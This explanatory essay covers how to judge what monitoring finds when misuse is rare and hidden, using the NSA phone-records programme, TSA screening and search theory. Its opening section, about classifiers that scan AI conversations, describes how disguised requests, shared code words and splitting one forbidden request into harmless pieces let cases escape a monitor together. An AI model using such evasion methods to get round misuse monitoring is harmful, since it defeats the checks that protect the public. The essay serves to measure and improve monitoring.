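# How much misuse intensive monitoring finds when misuse is rare and hidden

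## What monitoring yield measures and what it leaves out

Monitoring for rare misuse means searching a large volume of mostly innocent activity for a few cases that someone has tried to hide. Customs officers, tax inspectors, anti-doping laboratories and game wardens do this, as do companies that scan conversations with their AI systems for users who want help building a weapon or breaking into a computer. Such searches usually find little. This can mean that there was little to find, that the search missed most cases, or that it scared offenders away. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know which steps produced the number of finds and which of those steps anyone has measured.

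### From items to confirmed cases

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system holds 10 million conversations in a month. In ten of them, the user wants help with a serious crime and disguises the purpose. A classifier (a program that labels text as suspicious or innocent) reads the conversations and raises alerts, and human reviewers decide which alerts are real.

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the true share of items that involve the target behaviour, here one in a million. *Coverage* is the share of all activity that the monitoring looks at: 100% if the classifier reads everything, less if some customers' conversations are off limits. *Detection probability* is the chance that a real case within coverage sets off an alert. For a classifier the usual word is recall, and 80% will do for the example. Reviewers then have to recognise a real case when they see one, and suppose that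 they manage this three times in four. Multiplying gives the number of cases that the company should expect to confirm:

expected finds = items × base rate × coverage × detection probability × share of alerts correctly resolved by reviewers

That is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 6. The last factor applies only to alerts on real cases; how reviewers handle false alerts is discussed below. The *yield* of the monitoring is this number of confirmed cases divided by a measure of effort, such as money spent, patrol hours or items searched.

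Six confirmed cases would also be the expected result in very different months:

| Situation | Real cases | Coverage | Detection probability | Real alerts that reviewers confirm | Expected finds | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse is scarce | 10 | 100% | 80% | 75% | 6 | 4 |
| The classifier reads a tenth of the traffic | 100 | 10% | 80% | 75% | 6 | 94 |
| The classifier is nearly blind to the behaviour | 200 | 100% | 4% | 75% | 6 | 194 |
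| Reviewers wave almost everything through | 150 | 100% | 80% | 5% | 6 | 144 |

A company that announces only that it found six cases of misuse hasn't disclosed how much misuse there was or what share its monitoring caught. The six could come from a month when misuse was scarce or from one when the classifier missed nearly all of it, and the sensible next step differs. Average yield is identical in both months, so it can't distinguish them. The useful measure here is *marginal yield*, which is what one more unit of effort finds that nobody would have found otherwise. Replacing the classifier with a perfect one would add 1.5 expected finds in the first month and 144 in the second.

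*Deterrence* occurs when people avoid misuse, or move it elsewhere, because they expect to be watched. It lowers the base rate before detection begins, so a very effective programme can have the same yield as an idle one.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one item. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. OpenAI warned that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially. In a 2026 post on recognising context, it added that signals may be spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A tool that scores messages one at a time could therefore cover every message and have nothing to detect in any of them.

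### Why most alerts are false

The classifier in the example catches eight of the ten real cases. It also makes mistakes about innocent conversations, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it flags. Let this be 0.1%, one in a thousand. There are almost 10 million innocent conversations, so the mistakes come to about 10,000. The *hit rate*, which for a classifier's alerts also goes by the name of precision, is the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

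8 ÷ (8 + 10,000) ≈ 0.08%

Roughly one alert in 1,250 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewers spend about 834 hours on the month's alerts and confirm six cases, or about 139 hours per confirmed case. Besides missing real cases, reviewers may confirm false ones. If they wrongly confirm one false alert in a thousand, they add ten spurious cases to the six real ones, making the published yield too high.

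Catching all ten cases instead of eight raises the hit rate only from 0.08% to 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90%, while still catching eight, raises it to 0.8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could make only eight false alerts in 10 million conversations. Lowering the alert threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent conversations, up to the point where the classifier flags everything and has perfect recall.

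The base-rate fallacy is the neglect of the base rate when judging what an alert means. Axelsson gave an early account of the problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. That makes 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them hostile. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems far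 more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario.

Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships also suggested to Axelsson that people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. A security officer who has learned to ignore alarms will ignore the real one too, so a low hit rate reduces the last factor of the yield chain. According to a 1948 source that Axelsson cites, burglars were advised to exploit this by tackling an alarm system during working hours, when the guards were used to false alarms.

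Error rates measured on a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use. The classifier of the running example would have a hit rate of 98.6% if 8% of items were real cases, but the same classifier has a hit rate of 0.08% when one item in a million is. For this reason *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as monitors, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%, though that is still far higher than the rates at issue here. Such reporting seems less established in criminal justice. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) observes that major validation studies of the tools that score defendants before trial typically report how well the scores rank people, but rarely how many "high-risk" flags prove correct at the threshold that courts use.

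Monitoring with a low hit rate can still be useful. An alert in the example raises the chance that a conversation is a real case from one in a million to one in 1,250, an 800-fold gain, and a second, more careful check can start from there. Whether that check is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden false alarms are. Bruce Schneier, in *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return*, contrasts detecting terrorists with detecting stolen credit cards. Card thieves are fairly numerous and follow a recognisable pattern, and a false alarm requires only a short phone call from the bank, which the cardholder does not mind. Terrorist plots are very rare and have no well-defined profile, and each false alarm takes up police time.

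### What finding nothing supports

A *null result* is a search that finds no confirmed case. How much it supports depends on what kind of search it was.

Suppose first that the company draws n conversations at random and that its readers never miss a real case. If the base rate is p, the chance that the sample contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n. So if the readers find no cases, the base rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and credited the formula to the statistician Hanley. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can exclude a death rate above 1%, but cannot claim that the rate is zero.

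If readers find no misuse in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the rule still allows a base rate of up to 3 in 10,000. In the example that would be 3,000 cases a month, when there are in fact ten. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would have to read 3 million conversations without finding a case. If the readers recognise only half of the cases they see, the limit doubles to 6/n, because the sample then bounds only the cases they would have recognised. The limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in later decisions, in the belief that this is conservative, may backfire. The calculation should include prior knowledge about the event.

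In a full search, the classifier reads every conversation, and the uncertainty is about its detection probability, d. If there are k real cases and each escapes independently of the others, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − d)ᵏ. Suppose two companies each truthfully report that they examined all 10 million conversations and found nothing. If the first company's classifier has d = 0.8, two real cases would both escape only 4% of the time, so its null result is strong evidence against there being even two. If the second company's classifier has d = 0.05, there would have to be fifty-eight real cases before the chance that all escape fell to about 5%.

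Biologists who search for invasive species have used this arithmetic for years, and some have measured d. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* (Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues, 2018) describes searches for the brown treesnake, which wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds. Researchers kept a known number of marked snakes in a fenced enclosure on Guam. A standard one-night search found any given snake with probability d = 0.07. With 117 snakes present, searchers should find 0.07 × 117 = 8.19 on average, and they have about a 0.03% chance of finding none.

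In 2014 a trap caught a snake near the seaport of Rota, an island that had been free of them. A response team walked 639 km of night searches and found no population. The researchers halved the detection probability, because snakes on a new island would be well fed and less active, and then calculated the team's chance of finding at least one snake at different population densities. It was 99% at one snake per four hectares, 60% at one per twenty hectares, and 17% at one per square kilometre. The null result is therefore strong evidence against a dense population but weak evidence against a sparse one, which is the kind one would expect soon after an arrival.

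### When cases escape together

The formula (1 − d)ᵏ multiplies the escape chances of separate cases, which is valid only if one case's escape doesn't change the chance that another escapes. *Detecting target species*, a paper on how many samples a survey needs, assumes in its model that the survey misses individuals independently of each other. That assumption may be tolerable for snakes in a forest, but it often fails for people who hide on purpose, because the best-hidden cases tend to be hidden in the same way. They share a code word, for example, or a habit of splitting one forbidden request into several harmless ones.

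Suppose the 80% detection probability is an average over two techniques. The classifier always catches the clumsy one, which accounts for 80% of past cases, and never catches the clever one, which accounts for the rest. If ten cases were independent, the chance that all of them escape would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten come from one group that uses a single technique, and that group is as likely as past offenders to use the clever one, the chance is 20%. Running the classifier again on the same conversations would not help, because it would miss the same ones.

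The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, involved a dependence of this sort. The aircraft carried two recorders, each with a beacon designed to emit sound under water. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance that a single beacon survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance that a ship's sensors would detect a working beacon within range at 0.9. If the beacons survive or fail independently, the chance of detecting at least one is 0.92. If they survive or fail together, it is 0.72. The analysts gave more weight to the second assumption and used 0.77. Two ships had listened for 31 days and heard nothing. The wreck lay in the area they had covered thoroughly, and the evidence suggests that both beacons had failed. The one that investigators recovered made no sound when they connected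 it to a charged battery.

### How far a null result should move belief

That search eventually succeeded because of how the analysts used its failures. They began with a map that weighted each location by its probability. After each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each location's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. For an area the ships had covered, that chance was 0.23, so the area became less likely but stayed on the map. Because they doubted the beacons, the analysts also drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. After two years of failure, the 2011 search began near the centre of the area and found the wreck within a week. A *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) remarks that the searchers would not have found it if they had treated the covered area as cleared.

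This is Bayes' rule, and it applies to any null result. Write D for the probability that the search would have found at least one case if there was misuse to find. Then:

odds of misuse after the null result = odds before × (1 − D)

How much a null result should lower the estimated probability of misuse depends on D, the chance that the search would have found misuse if it were there. Someone who starts at 50% should drop to about 5% after a null result if D is 0.95, but only to about 49% if D is 0.05.

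The chance that a search misses something that is present is different from the chance that it is present after a search finds nothing. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*. They looked for a fungus that kills salamanders in Europe, taking 11,189 samples at 594 sites, all but one of them in the United States. Every sample was negative. The rule of three, which would put the infected share below about 3 in 11,000, does not apply because the team chose sites by risk and accessibility and infections cluster in particular ponds. The team instead estimated how probable the fungus was at the sampled sites, given that they had not found it and a range of assumptions about how widespread it might be. If one animal in ten is infected and the chance of detecting the fungus on an infected animal is 0.75,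 sampling thirty animals gives a 90% chance of finding it at a site that has it. The team sampled at least thirty at only 184 sites. They still judged the fungus highly unlikely at the places they sampled, unless it was extremely widespread but infected very few animals at each site, a combination the survey was poorly suited to detect.

An empty search, however weak, can never confirm that offenders exist and are hiding well. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses a wartime argument, which it attributes to Warren, that the absence of sabotage confirmed the existence of a Fifth Column, a hidden group of saboteurs biding their time. Saboteurs might wait, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs, so it counts against their existence, if only slightly.

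Philosophers disagree about how much truth there is in the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Elliott Sober reads it charitably, as saying that absence is typically weak evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that absence is typically not *objective* evidence, because objective evidence requires an objective likelihood. This seems the more useful reading for monitoring. D is a likelihood, and if nobody has measured it, the strength of a null result depends on the searchers' opinion of their own search. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, rejects the idea that absence counts only where finding evidence was highly expected. Researchers who study the Earth's deep past argue from absence even though they seldom expect to find much. Brewer defends the practice as a framework for investigating the auxiliary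 hypotheses. Similarly, silence in the Atlantic search led the analysts to question the beacons as well as the location.

### Three ways to learn what a search missed

People tend to overestimate how well their own searches work. Stone and colleagues capped their sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because, in past experience, estimates from manufacturers and operators had been too high. They also assigned a 70% probability that the air search of the first six days had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Three kinds of check can replace such guesses with measurements.

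A *seeded test* plants known cases among ordinary ones and counts how many the monitoring finds. The snakes in the Guam enclosure were planted cases of this kind. If reviewers do not know which alerts come from planted cases, the test also measures their part in detection. Testers can plant only the cases they think of, so the detection probability they measure is likely to be too high for a monitor that faces inventive opponents. In trials for DARPA, the US defence research agency, experimenters inserted attacks into simulated network traffic, and Axelsson reports that detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were of a kind new to the detectors.

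*Random samples* avoid this bias in choosing cases. Reviewers examine items chosen at random, whether or not the monitoring flagged them, so they can find misuse that nobody had thought to look for. But unless the sample is very large, it will probably miss rare misuse. The running example has two undetected cases among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of containing one. Random samples work best when the behaviour is fairly common, and even then careful reviewers find only the misuse they can recognise.

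The remaining check is an independent estimate of prevalence from a source that does not share the monitor's blind spots, such as an anonymous survey or records that come to light later. If monitoring has confirmed six cases, an outside estimate of ten means that it works tolerably well, while an estimate of two hundred means that it misses 97%. These estimates have their own errors, partly because people lie in surveys. They also don't show why cases were missed. A company that learns of two hundred cases still has to use seeding or sampling to find out whether its classifier overlooked them, its reviewers dismissed them, or they were in traffic that it never read.

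## The US phone-records programme and the cost of each useful lead

From 2001 to 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, searched Americans' phone records for people in contact with suspected terrorists. It found very little. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published reviews of the searches in 2014 and 2020. For the second review, the FBI identified which of the NSA's findings it already had from other sources, which allows a rough estimate of what each useful lead cost.

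### From one number to the contacts of its contacts

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA was listening to a phone at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen when two of the future hijackers called it from a flat in San Diego. Landau and Lubin (2020) recount in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the agency heard only the Yemeni end and did not learn in time where the other end was. That October, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone records in bulk. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on surveillance requests in secret, brought the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and began ordering phone companies to deliver their records every day.

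A call detail record shows which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA wanted these records for every call to, from or within the United States. An analyst began with a "seed", a number linked to a suspected terrorist, and in the first "hop" looked up every number in contact with it. The second hop added those numbers' contacts, and until 2014 analysts could take a third. If every phone has 100 contacts and none overlap, one seed leads to 100 numbers after one hop, 10,000 after two and a million after three.

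Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Phone companies now kept the records and handed over those of a particular target and the target's contacts only when the NSA obtained a court order. The NSA obtained 40 orders in 2016, 40 in 2017 and 14 in 2018. In those years it received about 151 million, 534 million and 434 million records, counting duplicates.

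The 2018 total came from only 11 targets, or about 39 million records per target, according to the trade publication FCW. A target with 200 contacts, each making or receiving ten calls and texts a day, would bring in only 730,000 records a year. Most of the rest must have come from duplicates, targets with far more contacts, or contacts with very busy numbers.

### How 54 successes became one

After Snowden's leak, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that its surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events, a number he later gave as 54. Both figures covered the phone records and a second programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad, including their content. Alexander said Section 702 had contributed to over 90% of the cases. In December 2013 he said the phone records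 had played a part in eight.

The Board asked the intelligence agencies for every instance in which the phone records had proved useful. According to *Data Collection* (2021) by Dempsey, who was a member at the time, the Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect only once in seven years. That suspect, Basaaly Moalin, was sending small sums to the Somali militia al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In September 2020 the federal appeals court that heard his case, *United States v. Moalin*, held that the bulk collection had been unlawful. It also reviewed the classified file and concluded that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at his trial.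 The court added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, the file did not support it.

The Board released its report on 23 January 2014 (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*) and recommended by three votes to two that the government end the bulk programme. The majority held that Section 215 did not authorise the collection and that the programme had been of minimal value. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Brand argued that one can't judge a preventive programme only by whether it has already stopped an attack. Cook opposed ending the programme but urged the agencies to develop measures of what each programme contributes relative to their other tools. The FBI's comparison later supplied this information, which a count of successes leaves out.

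### Fifteen reports, two of them new to the FBI

The 2020 review covered the narrower programme that replaced bulk collection. That programme cost about $100 million from 2015 to 2019 and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. The NSA told the Board that this number was extremely low, and that a programme of similar length and cost should produce thousands or tens of thousands of reports. Over the same period, Section 702 surveillance contributed to 12,474 reports, counting only those that concerned Americans.

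One of the 15 reports followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, and two followed the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, both in 2016. The others concerned people with suspected terrorist ties, including a possible ISIS recruiter. Board staff read 14 of the reports and found that they were similar charts of a person's contacts, which combined the phone records with material from other collection programmes. A reader could not tell from the report itself what the phone records alone had added.

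The FBI therefore went through all 15. Eleven repeated information already in its files, and two more contained information that it had obtained by other legal means. Only two gave it something unique. After one of these, the FBI vetted a person and decided to take no further action. After the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation, which Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, describes as the programme's single significant investigation. The cost of a find depends heavily on which of these counts goes into the calculation:

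| What counts as a find | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence report | 15 | $6.7 million |
| A report with information not already in FBI files | 4 | $25 million |
| A report with information the FBI did not get by other means | 2 | $50 million |
| An investigation opened | 1 | $100 million |

Without the programme, the FBI would have missed the unique information in two reports. It would have lost little from the other 13, since it had the same information from elsewhere. The average of $6.7 million per report therefore overstates the programme's productivity by a factor of 7.5. Someone deciding whether to keep the programme, or to spend the $100 million on agents or translators instead, needs the cost per report with unique information, which was $50 million.

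Even that figure is uncertain, because the FBI made its comparison afterwards and neither agency knew of any feedback from the time on whether the reports had been useful. Some of the duplicates may have reached investigators before the FBI's own information did, which could have made them useful. But calling the report that led to the investigation "unique" overstates what it added, because it concerned a phone number that US authorities already knew and also drew on information collected under a different legal authority.

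### Could a search that found no domestic contact be worth having?

Counting reports undervalues the programme in one respect. If an analyst looks up an attacker's number and finds no suspicious contact in the United States, that may be welcome news, but it isn't counted as a find. The agencies called this negative reporting. Landau and Lubin list it among the benefits claimed for the bulk programme, because it let investigators put their resources where they were needed.

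As with any null result, how reassuring an empty search is depends on the detection probability, here the chance of revealing a domestic accomplice if there is one. Suppose that after an attack investigators think there is a 20% chance of an accomplice in the United States. An empty search lowers this to 5% if the detection probability is about 79%. Lowering it to 1%, which is closer to what most people mean by ruling something out, requires a detection probability of about 96%.

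Those figures are hard for a search of phone records to reach. The accomplice must have used ordinary calls or texts, the records must include them, and the analyst must recognise the contact as suspicious. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of detection is 73%, which is below even the weaker standard.

The first condition was probably the hardest to meet. The NSA told the Board that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's complete social network, because people also communicate in other ways. According to Landau and Lubin, terrorists with mobile phones had moved to internet-based applications, whose messages leave no call detail record. If only half of accomplices would have shown up in the records, an empty search lowers the 20% chance of an accomplice to 11%. If only a tenth would have, it lowers the chance only to 18%.

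The NSA could have estimated the detection probability by checking how often phone records connected pairs of conspirators whom the FBI had uncovered in other ways. The estimate would probably have been too high, since conspirators who get caught may also be careless with phones, but it would have given the claim of reassurance some basis.

Negative reporting is still useful. If a search with a detection probability of 50% finds nothing, the odds that the attacker had an accomplice roughly halve. An investigator with twenty leads and three days might reasonably use phone records this way to decide which leads to pursue first, but a negative result doesn't justify telling anyone that an attacker acted without domestic help.

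### The insurance argument

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA in 2001, defended bulk collection by pointing to the calls from San Diego to a number in Yemen. Had the programme existed then, he said, an analyst could have searched American phone records for the Yemen number and found the San Diego one. On this view the programme is like fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down.

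If a major attack would cost $10 billion, a $100 million programme breaks even if it has a 1% chance of preventing one. A programme with that chance will usually prevent nothing, so a record of no successes is only weak evidence against it. Even the bulk programme's seven-year record is weak evidence about rare events, because a programme that foiled a plot once every three years on average would still have about a 10% chance of foiling none in seven years.

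But the 1% has to be the chance of preventing an attack that nothing else would have prevented. Only two of the fifteen reports from 2015 to 2019 contained information that was new to the FBI. If the same share of leads that expose a plot were new, the programme would need a 7.5% chance of producing such a lead to have a 1% chance of producing one the FBI didn't already have. Fifteen reports are a small sample. A crucial lead might also be less likely than a routine one to have a duplicate, though nothing in the record supports this.

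The San Diego example has the same weakness. The NSA already knew the number in Yemen, so a targeted order could have required the phone companies to search their records for it. Bulk collection might have been faster, but it was not the only way to trace the calls to San Diego. In December 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed concluded that the information from bulk collection had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that conventional orders could readily have produced it in time. The FBI can also use a grand-jury subpoena to obtain a suspect's direct contacts, then seek further orders as new names emerge.

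Besides costing money, bulk collection intrudes on people's privacy. Dempsey points out that, by definition, it took in the records of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The more a programme intrudes on such people, the higher its chance of a rare success must be to justify the intrusion.

### Why the programme ended

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had found "technical irregularities" in the records it was receiving from phone companies, and that it had deleted three years' worth of records. It had no authority to hold some of them. A critic named Nojeim told FCW that, under the programme's two-hop design, one bad record on the first hop could generate a huge number of bad records on the second. By early 2019 the NSA had stopped using the programme, and it recommended that the government not seek to renew it.

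This legal and technical failure could have ended even a valuable programme, but officials gave low value as a separate reason. In August 2019 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to senators that the NSA had weighed the programme's intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data integrity. He didn't say in the letter which counted most. Value seems to have mattered a good deal, because the government had kept the earlier bulk programme going despite serious compliance failures between 2006 and 2009. The errors that broke the law also made the search less useful, because the NSA knew some of the records were faulty and told the Board that it hesitated to rely on them alone.

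The Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent, but the authority lapsed in March 2020. Dempsey thinks the United States may be the only country whose political branches have publicly ended a bulk surveillance programme. Britain kept its bulk powers, and David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made the case for bulk collection of communications data in 2016. He said his findings cast no doubt on the Board's. Landau and Lubin note that the British powers covered more than calls and texts, and that the two countries faced different terrorist threats.

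## Airport screening tested with hidden threats

An investigator can easily test airport screening by taping a dummy bomb to his back and joining the queue. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has undergone many such tests at its checkpoints, whereas nobody planted fake conspirators in the NSA's phone records to see whether analysts would find them. The TSA also spent about $900 million on a programme of watching how passengers behave. It had counts of arrests from the programme but no trustworthy measure of what the watchers missed.

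### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The programme was called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. TSA first tried it in 2003, began deploying it nationally in fiscal year 2007, and by 2012 had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. They worked in pairs, watching people queue and spending less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. They were trained to look for 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and gave passengers points for them. A passenger whose score passed a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score kept rising, or the officers found something like a forged document, they called the police.

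The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT twice. Its second review, *Aviation Security* (2013), covers 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Officers there referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and called the police about 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, so if any arrest counts as a find, 0.6% of referrals led to one. These airports had about 2,200 of the officers, or roughly three quarters. If they also accounted for three quarters of the $398 million that TSA spent on SPOT in those years, each arrest cost roughly $800,000.

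The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, undeclared currency, forged documents and outstanding warrants. The programme led to about 1,100 arrests between 2004 and 2008, and according to Newsday none was for terrorism. A TSA spokesman pointed instead to a person at Orlando airport in 2008 whose luggage contained components and instructions for a pipe bomb.

The lack of terrorism arrests is weak evidence against SPOT, because terrorists are so rare among air passengers. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports in the two years. Suppose thirteen of them were terrorists, or one in 100 million, and that SPOT was 52 times better than random selection at picking them out, the most favourable figure anyone has claimed. About one in 1.9 million people referred would then be a terrorist, and the 49 airports would take more than sixty years to make that many referrals.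 Officers referred so few people that each terrorist would have had less than a 1% chance of being among them, and SPOT would probably have missed all thirteen.

The one outside check on misses was that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports unnoticed, according to Security Magazine's *Behavior Detection Program at Airports May Not be Effective Says GAO* (2010). Not all of them were necessarily misses, because some may have had nothing to hide on the day they flew.

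### The study that compared SPOT with chance

The figure of 52 comes from a study that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, published in 2011. Officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT's procedures and 71,589 chosen at random. Passengers counted as "high-risk" if they carried forged documents or serious prohibited items, or if the police arrested them. SPOT selection was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome used.

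A random comparison group is the right approach because it shows what officers would have found without the behavioural signs, but GAO objected to how TSA ran the comparison. The officers searching passengers knew which ones came from the random group and may have searched them less carefully. Some officers didn't choose passengers at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger. TSA also collected 61% of the random cases but 33% of the SPOT cases in three summer months, so the two groups may have included different kinds of travellers.

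The scoring system distorted the arrest figures more. Passengers whom SPOT selected started the search with enough points for a referral, while random passengers started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, who had to be there for an arrest. SPOT passengers would therefore have had more arrests even if the two groups had been equally law-abiding. The reasons for arrest fit this explanation. Everyone arrested from the random group had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, but most of those arrested from the SPOT group had neither and were held for things like outstanding warrants or public drunkenness.

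GAO also reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people were 54% accurate at spotting deception from behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours of work. GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until it had valid evidence that the method worked.

DHS rejected the recommendation. It argued that much of the published research had little relevance to airports, that unpublished government research supported behaviour detection, and that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. GAO answered that it had read the research DHS supplied, and that the published studies included high-stakes settings such as a police interview with an accused murderer. GAO's case was stronger on the available evidence, but it showed only that SPOT was unproven and did not measure how many dangerous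 passengers the officers missed.

SPOT is unusually hard to evaluate with a seeded test because an investigator can't easily fake the fear of someone about to die. If officers overlooked him, DHS could reasonably say that he had shown no signs to notice. Checkpoints that search for objects don't have this problem, because an investigator can carry a dummy bomb through them.

### Three finds in seventy tests

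In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover DHS investigators had got mock weapons and explosives through TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, the investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the overall figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. A DHS spokesperson said the numbers in such reports never look good.

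Screeners found the hidden threat in three of seventy tests, a detection rate of about 4%. If the tests were independent, the true detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%, and even 12% is poor. But the investigators may have kept using the same few hiding places. In that case, the seventy tests would provide only about as much evidence as a handful of independent ones, and the result would reflect those hiding places more than checkpoints in general.

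John Roth, the inspector general of DHS, completed his report that September. The Washington Times (2015) said the tests took place at eight airports, although CBS 58 had reported dozens, and that investigators blamed technology, human error and TSA's procedures. "We found layers of security simply missing," Roth said. He couldn't say much more because, as Roth (2015) told a House committee in November, TSA classifies the results as secret, along with any analysis of trends or comparison between rounds.

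*Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (Roth, 2016) reports that Roth's office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. There was at least one more round after David Pekoske took over TSA. International Airport Review quotes a member of a congressional committee who called the classified briefing on the results "disturbing". The inspector general had made eight recommendations. The secrecy is defensible, since a list of what gets through would help attackers. But it means that the best-known measurement of US checkpoints is a leaked figure from 2015, and the public cannot tell whether detection has improved since then.

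A checkpoint can fail tests like these while confiscating things every day, because the number of seizures depends mostly on how many careless people fly and how well screeners catch them. Suppose that in one year 1,000 passengers forget a knife in their bag, and screeners find 90% of the knives. Another ten passengers hide weapons carefully, and screeners find 4% of those. The checkpoint can report 900 seizures even though nine or ten of the ten hidden weapons got through. If twice as many people forget their knives the next year, seizures will double even if the chance of finding a hidden weapon stays the same.

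The same problem affects SPOT's arrests. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed behaviour detection programmes in 2008. According to GAO, the group objected to treating success at identifying drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success at identifying terrorists.

### Why searchers miss what they rarely see

Some misses at checkpoints come from machines and procedures, but people also get worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rayed luggage. In the same task, volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

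In a simple model of screening, each bag gives a screener some amount of suspicion. Suspicion averages 0 for harmless bags and 3 for bags with a threat, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The screener stops a bag when her suspicion passes a threshold. With the threshold at about 1.5, she misses 7% of threats and stops 6% of harmless bags. With the threshold at about 2.5, she misses 30% of threats and stops fewer than 1% of harmless bags. She misses more threats at the higher threshold because she demands more evidence before stopping a bag, even though her eyesight and skill are the same.

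If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, the higher threshold cuts the screener's total errors from about 6.4% of bags to about 1%. The adjustment is sensible if the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but it is a bad one at an airport, because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the pattern this example assumes. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect, while their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Searchers may also give up sooner, before looking at the whole picture.

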